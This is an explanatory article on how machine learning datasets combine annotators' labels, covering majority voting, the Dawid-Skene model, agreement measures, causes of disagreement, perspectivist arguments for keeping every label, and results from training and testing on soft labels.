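# Majority-Vote Labels and Annotator Disagreement in Machine Learning Datasets

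## How several annotators' answers become one label

Much of machine learning depends on labelled datasets, which are collections of sentences, images or other items, each paired with the answer a model should learn to give. Many of those answers come from people called annotators, who might mark a comment as offensive or harmless, or pick a category for a photograph. Developers train a model on one part of the data and test it on another, so the model can learn errors from wrong labels and then be marked correct for repeating them.

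Annotators often disagree, yet most datasets keep a single "gold" label per item, which later users treat as correct. The most common way to combine several answers into one label is to take a majority vote. Since about 2015, a growing number of researchers have objected that voting discards information contained in the disagreement. The strength of this objection depends on why annotators disagree, which is hard to establish.

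### Experts, crowds and votes

The simplest way to label a dataset is to have one expert label everything. *Learning from Disagreement*, a survey by Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), explains why large projects stopped doing this. One person cannot label enough items, the quality of the labels depends on that person's skill, and labels for ambiguous or subjective material reflect that person's bias. Projects moved to having two or three experts label each item, after which a skilled annotator compared their answers and settled on one. This last step, called adjudication, can break ties and correct mistakes, but it is slow and expensive. Many projects therefore turned to crowdsourcing, where non-experts label items for small payments or as part of a game.

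When a crowd annotates a dataset, the usual shortcut is the majority-vote label, the one that most of an item's annotators chose. Some projects discard ties and others send them to an extra annotator. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of the papers with several labels to combine, 34% reported majority voting, 14% manual adjudication and 1% a statistical model. Another 46% did not clearly report how they combined the labels, so the true share that used majority voting is probably higher.

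A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. This makes sense if all annotators are equally reliable and make errors at random, which is how Klie and colleagues state the assumption. Crowds rarely meet it because they include careful annotators, careless ones, and people who rush through the task for the money.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard fix predates crowdsourcing and comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true condition. According to R Documentation's *anesthesia* page, their data came from five anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients from a standard form.

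The model gives each annotator a table of error rates. For every possible true label, the table holds the probability that this annotator answers with each of the available labels. One annotator might catch nearly all offensive comments and also flag a third of the harmless ones; another might do the reverse. If the true labels were known, anyone could fill in these tables by counting. If the tables were known, the true labels would be easy to estimate. Neither is known, so the method alternates between them:

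1. Start with a guess at the true labels. Each label's share of the votes will do.
2. Take the guesses as given, and work out every annotator's error table and how common each label is overall.
3. Take the tables as given, and recompute the probability of each label for each item. For a candidate label, multiply its overall frequency by the probability that each annotator would give the answer they gave if that label were true. Then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
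4. Go back to step 2, and repeat until the numbers settle.

This method uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure". It assigns each item its most probable label and, unlike a simple majority vote, also gives a measure of confidence in that label.

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) work through an example where the result goes against the majority. In it, 20% of items are truly A and 80% are truly B, and three annotators label one item A, A and B.

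- If the item is A, the first two annotators say A with probabilities 0.75 and 0.65, and the third says B with probability only 0.1. The product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975.
- If the item is B, the corresponding probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The product is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768.

After rescaling, A has a probability of 11% and B 89%. B's lead is partly due to A being rare, but B would still win, with 66%, if the two labels were equally common. The third annotator so rarely labels an A item as B that their one vote outweighs two from annotators who often confuse the labels.

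In practice the gain over voting varies a good deal. Uma and colleagues compared both methods with the gold labels of six datasets:

| What the annotators judged | Majority vote matches gold | Dawid-Skene matches gold |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | 79.7% | 79.1% |
| Whether a noun phrase introduces something new (Phrase Detectives) | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Whether a medical sentence states a cause | 74.6% | 76.0% |
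| Whether one statement follows from another | 90.3% | 92.9% |
| Type of scene in a photograph (LabelMe) | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Object in a tiny image (CIFAR-10H) | 99.2% | 99.3% |

The only large improvement is on Phrase Detectives, an online game whose players varied most in accuracy. The model gained little on the medical annotations, although those annotators varied almost as much.

Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the EM version of the method often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as though some annotator could never make a certain mistake. Their software avoids this problem by using a weak prior that annotators do better than a coin flip.

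### Measuring agreement

Dataset builders usually report how well their annotators agreed, as evidence that the labels are sound. With more than two annotators, the natural way to measure agreement is to count the pairs who agree. Five annotators form ten pairs. If they split three to two, the three form three agreeing pairs and the two form one, so observed agreement is 4/10, or 0.4. A four-to-one split gives 0.6. The formula for observed agreement in Fleiss' kappa gives the same result for the three-to-two split: (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains Fleiss' kappa and its alternatives.

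With only two labels to choose from, 0.4 is the lowest value five people can produce, so the raw figure flatters them. Chance-corrected measures allow for this. If A is the observed agreement and C the agreement that chance alone would give, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A chance-corrected agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When both labels are equally common, the agreement expected by chance, C, is 0.5. If every item splits three to two, observed agreement is 0.4 and the score is (0.4 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.2, which is below chance. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, calculates C from how often each annotator uses each label. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha calculate it from everyone's pooled labels, and alpha can also be calculated when some answers are missing.

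Chance-corrected agreement scores are easy to over-interpret. In one example from Passonneau and Carpenter, one category has 95% of the labels and two annotators agree on 90% of items. Chance would produce 90.5% agreement, so their score is −0.053. Passonneau and Carpenter count this against the measure, because good annotators can score badly on lopsided data. The score is fairer than it seems, since two annotators who each use the rare label 5% of the time and disagree on 10% of items never agree on a rare item. Passonneau and Carpenter also object that annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing, which is harder to answer. If two people are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, they will both be wrong on 4% of items, and those items will count as agreement.

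### Why annotators disagree

Uma and colleagues distinguish five possible causes of a low agreement score. The simplest is annotator error or a fault in the annotation software. In Phrase Detectives, for example, the software wrongly identified "most of all by her grandmother" as a noun phrase and asked players to classify it. Players disagreed because no answer was correct.

Overlapping categories are a fault of the labelling scheme. LabelMe asks annotators to put each photograph into one of eight categories, among them "street", "inside city" and "tall building". A city street with tall buildings fits all three. For 26% of the images whose gold label was "street", the majority chose "inside city". When Uma and colleagues merged the eight categories into three (coast, built-up scenes, and open or wooded country), the majority label matched the gold label for 95% of images, up 18 percentage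 points. Fewer categories will always raise agreement somewhat, but nearly four fifths of the mismatches disappeared, so most of them had been between similar categories.

Some items are themselves ambiguous. In a recorded dialogue about rail freight, one speaker asks the other to hook an engine up to a boxcar and "send it to Corning". "It" could mean the engine or the boxcar, and at that point in the dialogue it does not matter which. Tighter instructions do not always help with such items. When ten linguistics faculty members chose parts of speech for ten items from the Twitter dataset, they disagreed on eight.

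Annotators can also disagree because an item is difficult, meaning that it has a right answer but people cannot make it out. CIFAR images, for example, measure 32 by 32 pixels, and an animal may be too blurred for people to tell whether it is a deer or a horse. Finally, disagreement can come from subjectivity, where people understand an item but judge it differently, such as when they decide whether a tweet is sexist. Uma and colleagues regard subjectivity as the most serious challenge to the gold label, although none of their six datasets contains it.

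The share of disagreements due to each cause varies between projects. For OntoNotes, a large corpus of annotated text, the survey cites estimates that 43% of disagreements came from interface and scheme problems, 31% from ambiguity and 25% from annotator error. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) regroup the causes under data, task and annotator, and point out that they interact. For example, how readers interpret an ambiguous sentence may depend on who they are.

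### Outvoting error and outvoting opinion

The case for voting rests on a simple calculation. Suppose five annotators judge whether a text is offensive, each is right 80% of the time, and they err independently. The probability that at least three are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

The majority is right 94.2% of the time, well above any single member. With nine annotators the figure is 98.0%.

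Now suppose that no annotator makes a mistake, but 20% of the people who might have joined the panel sincerely find the text offensive and 80% do not. The probabilities are the same as before. A panel of five drawn at random has a 94.2% chance of outvoting the minority, and a panel of nine has a 98.0% chance. Adding annotators makes the label more accurate if dissent is error, but if dissent is opinion, it makes the minority more likely to be outvoted. The finished dataset then doesn't show that one person in five would have objected.

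Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat labelling as a collective decision that raises the same questions of fairness as an election. When a moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up, the majority's answer is a defensible choice, but it is a poorer guide to what the text is like.

The Dawid-Skene model does not solve the problem. As Xu and Jurgens observe, models of this family attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators. Someone from the 20% who repeatedly flags texts that the others do not will get a high estimated false-alarm rate, and the model will then give their answers less weight.

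### Asking the same person twice

Vote counts on a text cannot distinguish random error from settled opinion, because both produce the same splits at the same rates. Asking the same annotators to label the text again can distinguish them. In the example, two different annotators agree 68% of the time in either case (0.8² + 0.2²). One annotator asked twice will also repeat their own answer only 68% of the time if the dissent is random error, but will repeat it every time if the dissent is settled opinion.

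In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers label the same items twice, two weeks apart. On average, a worker matched their own earlier answer 74.2% of the time and another worker's answer 66.7% of the time. The team took 50 English items from each of four datasets, covering offensive language, sentiment, textual entailment (whether one statement follows from another) and anaphora (whether an expression refers to something). They picked items on which the original annotators had disagreed strongly. Thirty crowdworkers in the United States began the first task, and 16 completed all four tasks both times.

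| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement with self |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Textual entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% |

On average, two people disagreed on about 33% of answers, and one person disagreed with themselves on about 26%. These averages fit random error much better than settled opinion, because individual inconsistency was large enough to produce roughly three quarters of the disagreement between people. The gap between the two rates, which might reflect stable differences of opinion, was widest for entailment, supposedly an objective task, and only six points for offensive language.

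This finding counts against reading every split vote as a clash of perspectives, but the study was small and used deliberately contentious items, and some workers may not have been paying attention. Changing an answer is also not always a mistake. A person torn between two fair readings of an ambiguous sentence may honestly choose one in March and the other in April, and the change is then evidence of the sentence's ambiguity.

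Abercrombie and colleagues had hoped to use the two measures together to sort individual items, taking steady disagreement as a sign of subjectivity and unsteady disagreement as a sign of ambiguity or poor work. But two postdoctoral researchers who classified the items by eye agreed poorly with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), and their classifications did not explain the agreement scores. Other data is scarce, and the team's review found only 56 papers reporting self-agreement in an archive of more than 80,000.

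Expertise may not prevent inconsistent labeling. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's function, three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Although the expert had devised the seven labels, agreement with their own earlier labels reached a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person doing an unusual task.

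*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a more direct way to find mistakes. Four annotators labelled 500 entailment items, drawn from a set with known disagreement, and explained their labels. They then reviewed their own and one another's labels and explanations, and rejected those they judged invalid. The number of items with more than one label fell after the self-checks and again after the peer checks, though some variation remained. A rejection in a self-check is better evidence of error than one in a peer check, which may reflect another difference of opinion.

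## Medical sentences and the case for keeping every label

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued that disagreement among annotators is information about the item, and that a dataset should record it. Their evidence came from medical text. Aroyo had been collecting training data to adapt Watson, IBM's question-answering system, to medicine, and Welty had helped lead the Watson team.

Aroyo and Welty's task was relation extraction, in which a program identifies how a sentence connects two medical terms. To produce training examples, they showed people sentences with both terms highlighted and asked which relation each sentence expressed. The options were twelve relations from a large medical vocabulary, such as "treats", "causes" and "side effect", plus "none" for no relation and "other" for a relation not on the list. People could choose more than one option.

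### Seven myths

Aroyo and Welty dispute seven beliefs about annotation, which they call myths: every item has one correct interpretation, disagreement is bad, detailed guidelines help, one annotator per item is enough, experts annotate better, all examples are equally good, and a labelled dataset stays valid forever.

They dispute the idea that each sentence has a single correct interpretation, using the example of a sentence about patients with kidney failure who show signs of a disease after receiving gadolinium agents. Some annotators chose "causes" and others "side effect". The vocabulary defines a cause as strictly sufficient for its effect and a side effect as something a drug may bring about, but neither experts nor laypeople could tell which of the two a sentence expressed.

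Two sentences about antibiotics and typhus show why disagreement can be useful. One describes antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, and every annotator chose "treats". The other says that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, and annotators split between "treats" and "prevents". A reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it, so it is a poorer example for a program to learn from.

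Detailed guidelines can hide this kind of problem. An older annotation project told its annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, annotators should label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the nation's capital as expressing that she is located in the capital. The rule produces agreement, but on a reading many people would reject.

### How many annotators, and which ones

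At the time, projects often had a single annotator label more than 90% of their examples. Aroyo and Welty gave the same 30 sentences to groups of 10, 20 and 30 crowdworkers. The overall distribution of choices looked the same with 20 workers per sentence as with 30, but different with 10. In further experiments, they found that 15 was the lowest number of workers that gave a stable distribution, though they expected this number to vary between subject areas.

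The comparison of 10, 20 and 30 workers adds up the choices across all 30 sentences, so its totals vary less by chance than the figures for any one sentence. If half of all possible workers would choose a relation, the share who choose it in a sample of 15 has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 15), or 13 percentage points. Fifteen workers are therefore enough to tell a clear sentence from a contested one, but not to measure small differences.

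Medical experts agreed with one another on only 30% of sentences. With 30 crowdworkers per sentence, the crowd's choices included 91% of the experts' annotations, but 30 people choosing from a short list will cover most plausible answers. Where the experts did agree, the crowd's most popular choice matched theirs 95% of the time. This is better evidence, although those sentences were probably easier to label.

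The overall accuracy figures were 0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for the experts. These are plain averages over the twelve relations, and a single relation puts the crowd ahead:

| Relation | Crowd accuracy | Expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Prevents | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Diagnoses | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Symptom | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Average without "associated with" | 0.80 | 0.84 |

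The experts did better on seven of the twelve relations. They also scored higher on two summary measures that Aroyo and Welty do not define, "rank" (0.98 to 0.73) and "top" (1.00 to 0.74). The figures are some evidence that a crowd can come close to experts on this task, at least on average.

The experts, however, tended to err by relying on what they already knew about medicine. One sentence describes a physician as the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease, while the crowd saw no stated relation. The crowd's literal reading is more useful for a program that must learn how text expresses causes.

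### The crowd truth scores

Aroyo and Welty call their method crowd truth. It turns the ticks into scores as follows:

1. Write each worker's answer as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Here it has 14 positions, one per option, with a 1 for each option the worker ticked and a 0 for the rest.
2. Add up the workers' vectors to get a sentence vector, which holds the number of ticks for each option.
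3. Score each option by the cosine between the sentence vector and a vector with a single 1 in that option's position. A cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For an option with n ticks, it equals n divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared counts.
4. Take the highest score as the sentence's clarity.

In Aroyo and Welty's published counts, sentence 735 has 13 ticks, all for "symptom". Its clarity is 13/√(13²) = 1. Sentence 736 has 2 ticks for "causes", 2 for "symptom", 1 for "associated with", 3 for "none" and 4 for "other". Its clarity is

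4 / √(2² + 2² + 1² + 3² + 4²) = 4 / √34 ≈ 0.69

Aroyo and Welty print 0.61 for sentence 736, a figure that does not follow from their counts. By either their figure or the one calculated from the counts, the sentence is much less clear than sentence 735. Choosing the most popular label would make sentence 735 "symptom" and sentence 736 "other". The finished dataset would not show that "symptom" received every tick for sentence 735, while "other" received only a third of the ticks for sentence 736.

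Aroyo and Welty give clearer sentences more weight when they train and test their program, so mistakes on confusing sentences count less against it. They also treat each score as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation. This is hard to accept, because a third of the ticks becomes a score of 0.69, and the five non-zero scores for sentence 736 add up to 2.06. Plain shares of the ticks would separate the two sentences just as well and be easier to interpret.

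The clarity score also gives similar values to sentences with different problems. Sentence 745 has 5 ticks for "causes", 4 for "side effect", 3 for "manifestation", 2 for "symptom" and 1 for "associated with", so its clarity is 5/√55, or 0.67. Its annotators all saw a connection but differed over which of several related labels to use. Most of the ticks on sentence 736 went to "other" and "none", which suggests that the list of relations was a poor fit. The full counts are worth keeping alongside any score because they show this difference.

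Aroyo and Welty also score the workers, because some unusual answers should be discarded. For each sentence a worker labelled, they take the cosine between that worker's vector and the sum of everyone else's, then average the cosines. On sentence 736, a worker who ticked only "other" would score 3/√27, or 0.58, while one who ticked only "associated with" would score 0, because nobody else chose it. They leave out the least clear sentences to avoid penalising workers for a bad batch. They also measure how often each worker agrees with each other worker. They count workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other worker.

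### Uncertain labels and relative truth

Aroyo and Welty conclude from these results that, outside mathematics, "truth is entirely relative" and has most to do with agreement and consensus. Their examples do not require this conclusion. The wartime typhus sentence is vague, and every annotator could accept that fact about it. Whether gadolinium causes the disease doesn't depend on how many people tick "causes". Someone who believes in a single truth can look at the same counts and conclude that some sentences contain too little information to settle the label.

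Aroyo and Welty themselves rely on correct answers. An accuracy of 0.81 can only be calculated by comparison with reference answers, and they do not say how they set theirs. Their criticism of the experts assumes that the haemophilia sentence really does not state a cause.

Their worker filter is less strict than a majority vote, but it still tests quality by agreement. A small group with a shared minority view can pass because its members agree with one another. A careful worker whose reading nobody shares looks much like someone clicking at random. Asking the two to repeat the task would help tell them apart.

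The practical claim is easier to defend. Researchers can use counts of annotators' choices to find vague sentences, badly chosen categories and careless workers, none of which they could find from a single label.

### Releasing the labels

Vote counts still don't show who chose which label. Suppose five people label ten comments, and every comment splits four to one. The counts are the same whether one person dissented on all ten comments or each person dissented on two. But a lone dissenter suggests a settled difference of opinion or a misread instruction, while dissent spread across all five people looks more like accidental errors.

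In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) asked dataset builders to publish disaggregated labels, which keep each annotator's answers separate. They also asked builders to share information about annotators' backgrounds where they can do so responsibly, and to document how they recruited annotators and assigned their work.

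One study tested whether majority-vote labels represent all annotators equally by comparing each annotator's answers with the majority's on eight yes-or-no tasks. The tasks covered hate speech, sentiment, and whether a text expressed each of six emotions. On disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. On sentiment, agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481 annotators.

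Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that a low score might reflect carelessness. Disgust was also one of 28 emotions annotators could choose from and was probably rare, which can lower kappa. But with only three or four labels per item on average, counting each annotator's own vote in the majority makes agreement look higher than it is.

Prabhakaran and colleagues then compared social groups on the sentiment data. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation about 0.26). The reported test implies 2,390 observations, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators. If the test counted some people more than once, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Differences by gender and political affiliation were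 not significant. The results show much more clearly that majority votes leave out individual annotators' views than that they leave out the views of particular groups.

### The manifesto and two kinds of perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that annotators' differing judgements should be kept and used rather than reduced to one label. Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know It*, made an early case for it, but only for highly subjective tasks such as judging offensive language. Basile held that every annotator's opinion is correct on these tasks and that dataset builders should always publish the individual annotations. For a task like choosing parts of speech, Basile thought disagreement usually came from mistakes or different readings of the rules.

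Basile supported the argument with a simulation in which ten artificial annotators, in two equal groups, labelled 1,000 items. The difficulty setting controlled how often annotators made mistakes, and the subjectivity setting controlled how often the label depended on an annotator's group. As subjectivity rose, the accuracy of a classifier trained on majority-vote labels became a poorer guide to difficulty. Accuracy tracked difficulty much more clearly when each annotator had a separate classifier. This shows that voting can make difficulty and subjectivity hard to tell apart, but two equal groups are the worst case for a vote, because a single mistake can decide the label when the groups disagree.

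The Perspectivist Data Manifesto turned such proposals into a public campaign. Basile is one of its main proponents, according to the biography in Basile (2024), *Modeling and Evaluation for Perspectivist NLP*. The manifesto was online by June 2022, when Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues (2022), in *1st Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP*, planned a repository of datasets that would build on its work. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, who circulated the document, list its three requests to researchers:

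- Do not publish annotated language resources with aggregated labels alone.
- Promote perspectivist methods to colleagues and in footnotes to papers.
- Send in links to relevant papers and to public datasets with disaggregated labels.

Publishing the individual labels is a modest request, because a project can still take a vote and release a gold label alongside them. Basile's 2024 abstract describes a more radical aim, to "never aggregate human annotations", which would rule out the vote.

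Cabitza, Campagner and Basile distinguish weak from strong perspectivism in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023). In the weak version, researchers gather labels from many people, or let them discuss the item, and then settle on one label, usually by vote. In the strong version, they keep all the labels when they train or test a model. The simplest way is to copy each training item once per label. If three annotators find a comment offensive and two do not, the training data contains three copies labeled offensive and two labeled not offensive.

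Under this definition, an ordinary crowdsourced dataset with majority-vote labels can count as weakly perspectivist, so weak perspectivism is hard to distinguish from the practice that perspectivists criticise. Frenda and colleagues use the term for work that collects and analyses disaggregated labels without training or testing models on them. Their distinction is clearer because it excludes projects that discard the individual labels after the vote.

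Cabitza and colleagues also extend perspectivism to tasks that most people consider objective. In one example, 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of them. They conclude that the majority label represented everyone poorly. But patients need a correct diagnosis, whether or not it represents the radiologists' views, and agreement rates don't measure how often the majority was right. A doctor may still want to know that the experts were split, which is a good reason to keep their answers. Cabitza and colleagues accept that some divergent labels come from error or inattention, and they list distinguishing these from labels that reflect subjectivity as an open problem.

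### When a project needs one reading

Some projects have good reasons to discourage differences of opinion. As Frenda and colleagues recount, Röttger and colleagues distinguished two kinds of annotation in 2022. Descriptive annotation, which includes perspectivist annotation, encourages annotators to give their own views so that the dataset captures a range of beliefs. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one specified belief or policy. Röttger and colleagues recommend neither over the other.

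If a platform's rules ban threats but allow insults, an annotator who marks an insult as a violation because it is hurtful has answered a different question from the one the platform asked. Counting that answer as a valid perspective would misstate the rule. The guideline about geographic relations is partly defensible for the same reason. If a project needs that convention, its annotators should follow it, but the resulting labels do not show how people naturally read the sentence.

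The distinction limits what perspectivists can ask of training and testing, but it does much less to weaken the case for publishing disaggregated labels. In a prescriptive project, a split vote may mean that someone misread the rule or that the rule is unclear, and the individual labels help the project's designers find out which.

### The costs of keeping every label

In their critique *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism but find several of its problems unsolved, including quality control. Projects need to remove careless answers, but they usually find them by looking for disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues expect perspectivist methods to have limited use until researchers can maintain quality without discarding disagreement.

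The request for annotators' backgrounds also conflicts with privacy. The sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed had two Middle Eastern annotators and one non-binary annotator. They left such small groups out of their comparison for lack of data, but releasing those labels with demographic details could make the annotators easy to identify. Fleisig and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving training, methods that need less data, and giving communities control over their own data.

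Cost also matters, and researchers are under pressure to collect data quickly. Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 annotators per item for yes-or-no questions, and Aroyo and Welty needed about 15. The three datasets in Prabhakaran and colleagues' study averaged between 3.1 and 4.2 labels per item. Publishing those labels lets researchers study the annotators, but three or four answers give little evidence of how a wider population would divide over a particular comment.

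More datasets with disaggregated labels are nevertheless becoming available. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) describes 24 in that field. For thirteen of them, the builders released the individual labels along with the aggregated ones, as the manifesto recommends. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) collects 46 English datasets with differing annotator judgements. Information about the annotators is scarcer. Frenda and colleagues found that few datasets included it, although Xu and Jurgens note that researchers have released more data since then.

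Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2022 observation by Plank that most perspectivist papers, which keep every annotator's label, still tested their models against averaged gold labels. Under such a test, a model can score lower for correctly predicting a minority's judgement.

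## Training and testing on disagreement across six datasets

A hard evaluation counts how often a model matches the gold label, the one label treated as correct for each item. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, argued that this is the wrong test for many tasks. Some items have more than one correct answer, and even where there is only one, annotators disagree so often that it is hard to settle on a gold label. Machine translation researchers accepted long ago that a sentence has many good translations, and their standard metrics allow several reference answers. Basile and colleagues think classification has the same problem to a lesser degree. They also reject the proposal to test models only on items that annotators agree about, because it raises scores by leaving out the difficult part of the task.

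Their main alternative is soft evaluation, which compares a model's predicted probabilities with a soft label. A soft label is a probability distribution over the possible labels, usually the share of annotators who chose each. If three of five annotators find a comment offensive, its soft label is (0.6, 0.4).

The argument is strongest where several answers are defensible. But if two of five people mistake a blurred deer for a horse, soft evaluation gives a model credit for predicting their mistake. Predicting mistakes can still be useful, since a 60% probability for "deer" indicates that the picture is hard to make out, but it is a different skill from identifying the animal.

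### The soft loss

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. If p is the target probability of a label and q the predicted one, then

loss = −Σ p × ln q

where the sum runs over all the labels. With a majority-vote label, the target is 1 for the winning label and 0 for the rest. A soft loss uses the soft label as the target instead. For a comment that splits annotators three to two, the two targets rank the same predictions in opposite orders:

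| Prediction | Loss with soft label (0.6, 0.4) | Loss with majority-vote label (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.85 | 0.01 |

Under the majority-vote label, the model has the lowest loss when it is almost certain. Under the soft label, near-certainty leads to a high loss because the model gave a probability of only 0.01 to an answer that two people chose, which alone adds 0.4 × −ln 0.01 ≈ 1.84 to the loss.

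The 0.67 is the lowest possible loss for this comment. Subtracting it from the soft loss gives another common loss, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. This amount does not depend on the model's prediction, so the same prediction minimizes both losses. Repeated labelling copies an item once per vote, so the five copies of this comment have a total loss exactly five times the soft loss.

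### Four families of methods

Uma and colleagues compared training methods on the six datasets whose majority-vote and gold labels they had examined. They used one model design per dataset, trained it 10 or 30 times with each method, and averaged the scores. The methods fall into four families:

- Aggregate the votes into one label, by majority or with a model such as Dawid-Skene.
- Filter out items with low agreement, or give them less weight.
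- Learn directly from all the labels, with a soft loss or repeated labelling, for example.
- Combine gold and soft labels. One version has two outputs, trains one on each kind of label, and adds the two losses.

The table gives results for two of the datasets. A lower cross-entropy is better.

| Training method | Parts of speech: accuracy | Parts of speech: cross-entropy | CIFAR-10H images: accuracy | CIFAR-10H images: cross-entropy |
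|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | 89.08% | 3.346 | 65.57% | 2.607 |
| Majority vote | 78.09% | 2.583 | 65.31% | 2.627 |
| Repeated labelling | 79.23% | 1.787 | 68.46% | 1.062 |
| Soft loss (KL) | 79.96% | 1.279 | 66.58% | 1.109 |
| Gold and soft labels, two outputs | 90.11% | 1.382 | 62.33% | 4.032 |

In part-of-speech tagging, training on gold labels gives much better accuracy than training with the soft loss, but much worse cross-entropy. Most of the accuracy gap comes from the crowd's answers. The crowd's majority label matches the gold label for 79.7% of words, and models trained on crowd labels score between 78% and 80%. These models have learned the crowd's answers, so they lose accuracy where the crowd and the experts differ. The pattern is the same for the medical sentences, where crowd-trained models score about 75%, close to the majority vote.

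Soft evaluation compares a model's predictions with the distribution of the crowd's labels, so the gold-trained model is now the one trained on a different kind of label from the test's. It also learned to make confident predictions, which soft evaluation penalizes when annotators split. Uma and colleagues admit that this reversal "may seem obvious in retrospect", since models do best when the test uses the kind of label they trained on. The two-output model learned both kinds and did well on part-of-speech tagging under both hard and soft evaluation.

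On parts of speech, the soft loss had a further advantage over repeated labelling. Uma and colleagues trained the soft-loss models on smoothed labels and scored every model against those same labels, but they trained the repeated-labelling models on the raw votes. This probably explains part of repeated labelling's worse cross-entropy. They smoothed the labels with a softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each tag's vote count and then rescales the results to add up to one. In one of their examples, a word has two votes for "adposition" and one each for "noun", "pronoun" and "adjective". The softmax gives "adposition" 0.31 instead of its 0.4 share of the votes, and spreads about a third of the probability over eight tags that nobody chose. On CIFAR-10H, where they used plain vote shares, repeated labelling did slightly better than the soft loss.

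CIFAR-10H is also where crowd labels beat gold labels on both measures. Each image has about 51 labels, and the annotators were right 95% of the time on average, partly because the dataset's builders had removed anyone below 75%. The votes therefore show which images are hard to make out and what they resemble, with few careless errors mixed in. (Accuracy is low for every method, probably because the models had only 7,000 training images.)

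Repeated labelling's lead of almost two points over the soft loss is harder to explain, because the two methods are closely related. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found that training on individual votes beat soft labels on CIFAR-10H only when each image had few votes. With the full distribution, the two approaches performed equally well. The lead in the earlier comparison may therefore come from training details, such as how often each image appeared.

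Whether soft labels win even under soft evaluation depends on the measure. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average, has an upper limit, so a few confident mistakes cannot dominate the score. Lower scores are better, and on CIFAR-10H gold training (0.405) does slightly better than the soft loss (0.428). A method that learns each annotator's errors during training has the best divergence, 0.368, but one of the worst cross-entropies, 3.507.

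### Filtering and the choice of dataset

Removing contested items from the training data can lower accuracy, even though it seems a natural way to get rid of bad examples. When Uma and colleagues dropped every item with below-average agreement, accuracy with majority-vote labels fell from 78.1% to 72.2% on parts of speech and from 90.7% to 68.5% on Phrase Detectives. With gold labels, which filtering could hardly improve, accuracy on parts of speech still fell from 89.1% to 79.8%.

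Filtering shrinks the training data and skews it. In the part-of-speech data, annotators agree more about nouns than about other words, so dropping contested words removes too many verbs, adverbs and other non-nouns. In the entailment data, annotators agree more often when one statement follows from the other, so filtering leaves too few training examples where it doesn't.

The exception is LabelMe, the photographs with overlapping categories, where filtering raised accuracy from 80.2% to 86.1%. Photographs in LabelMe have at most three labels, so the filter kept only those whose annotators were unanimous. Many of the photographs it removed had a majority label that differed from the gold label. With gold labels, filtering lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 94.6%. Filtering therefore seems to have helped by removing wrong labels, since contested photographs were still useful examples when their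 labels were right.

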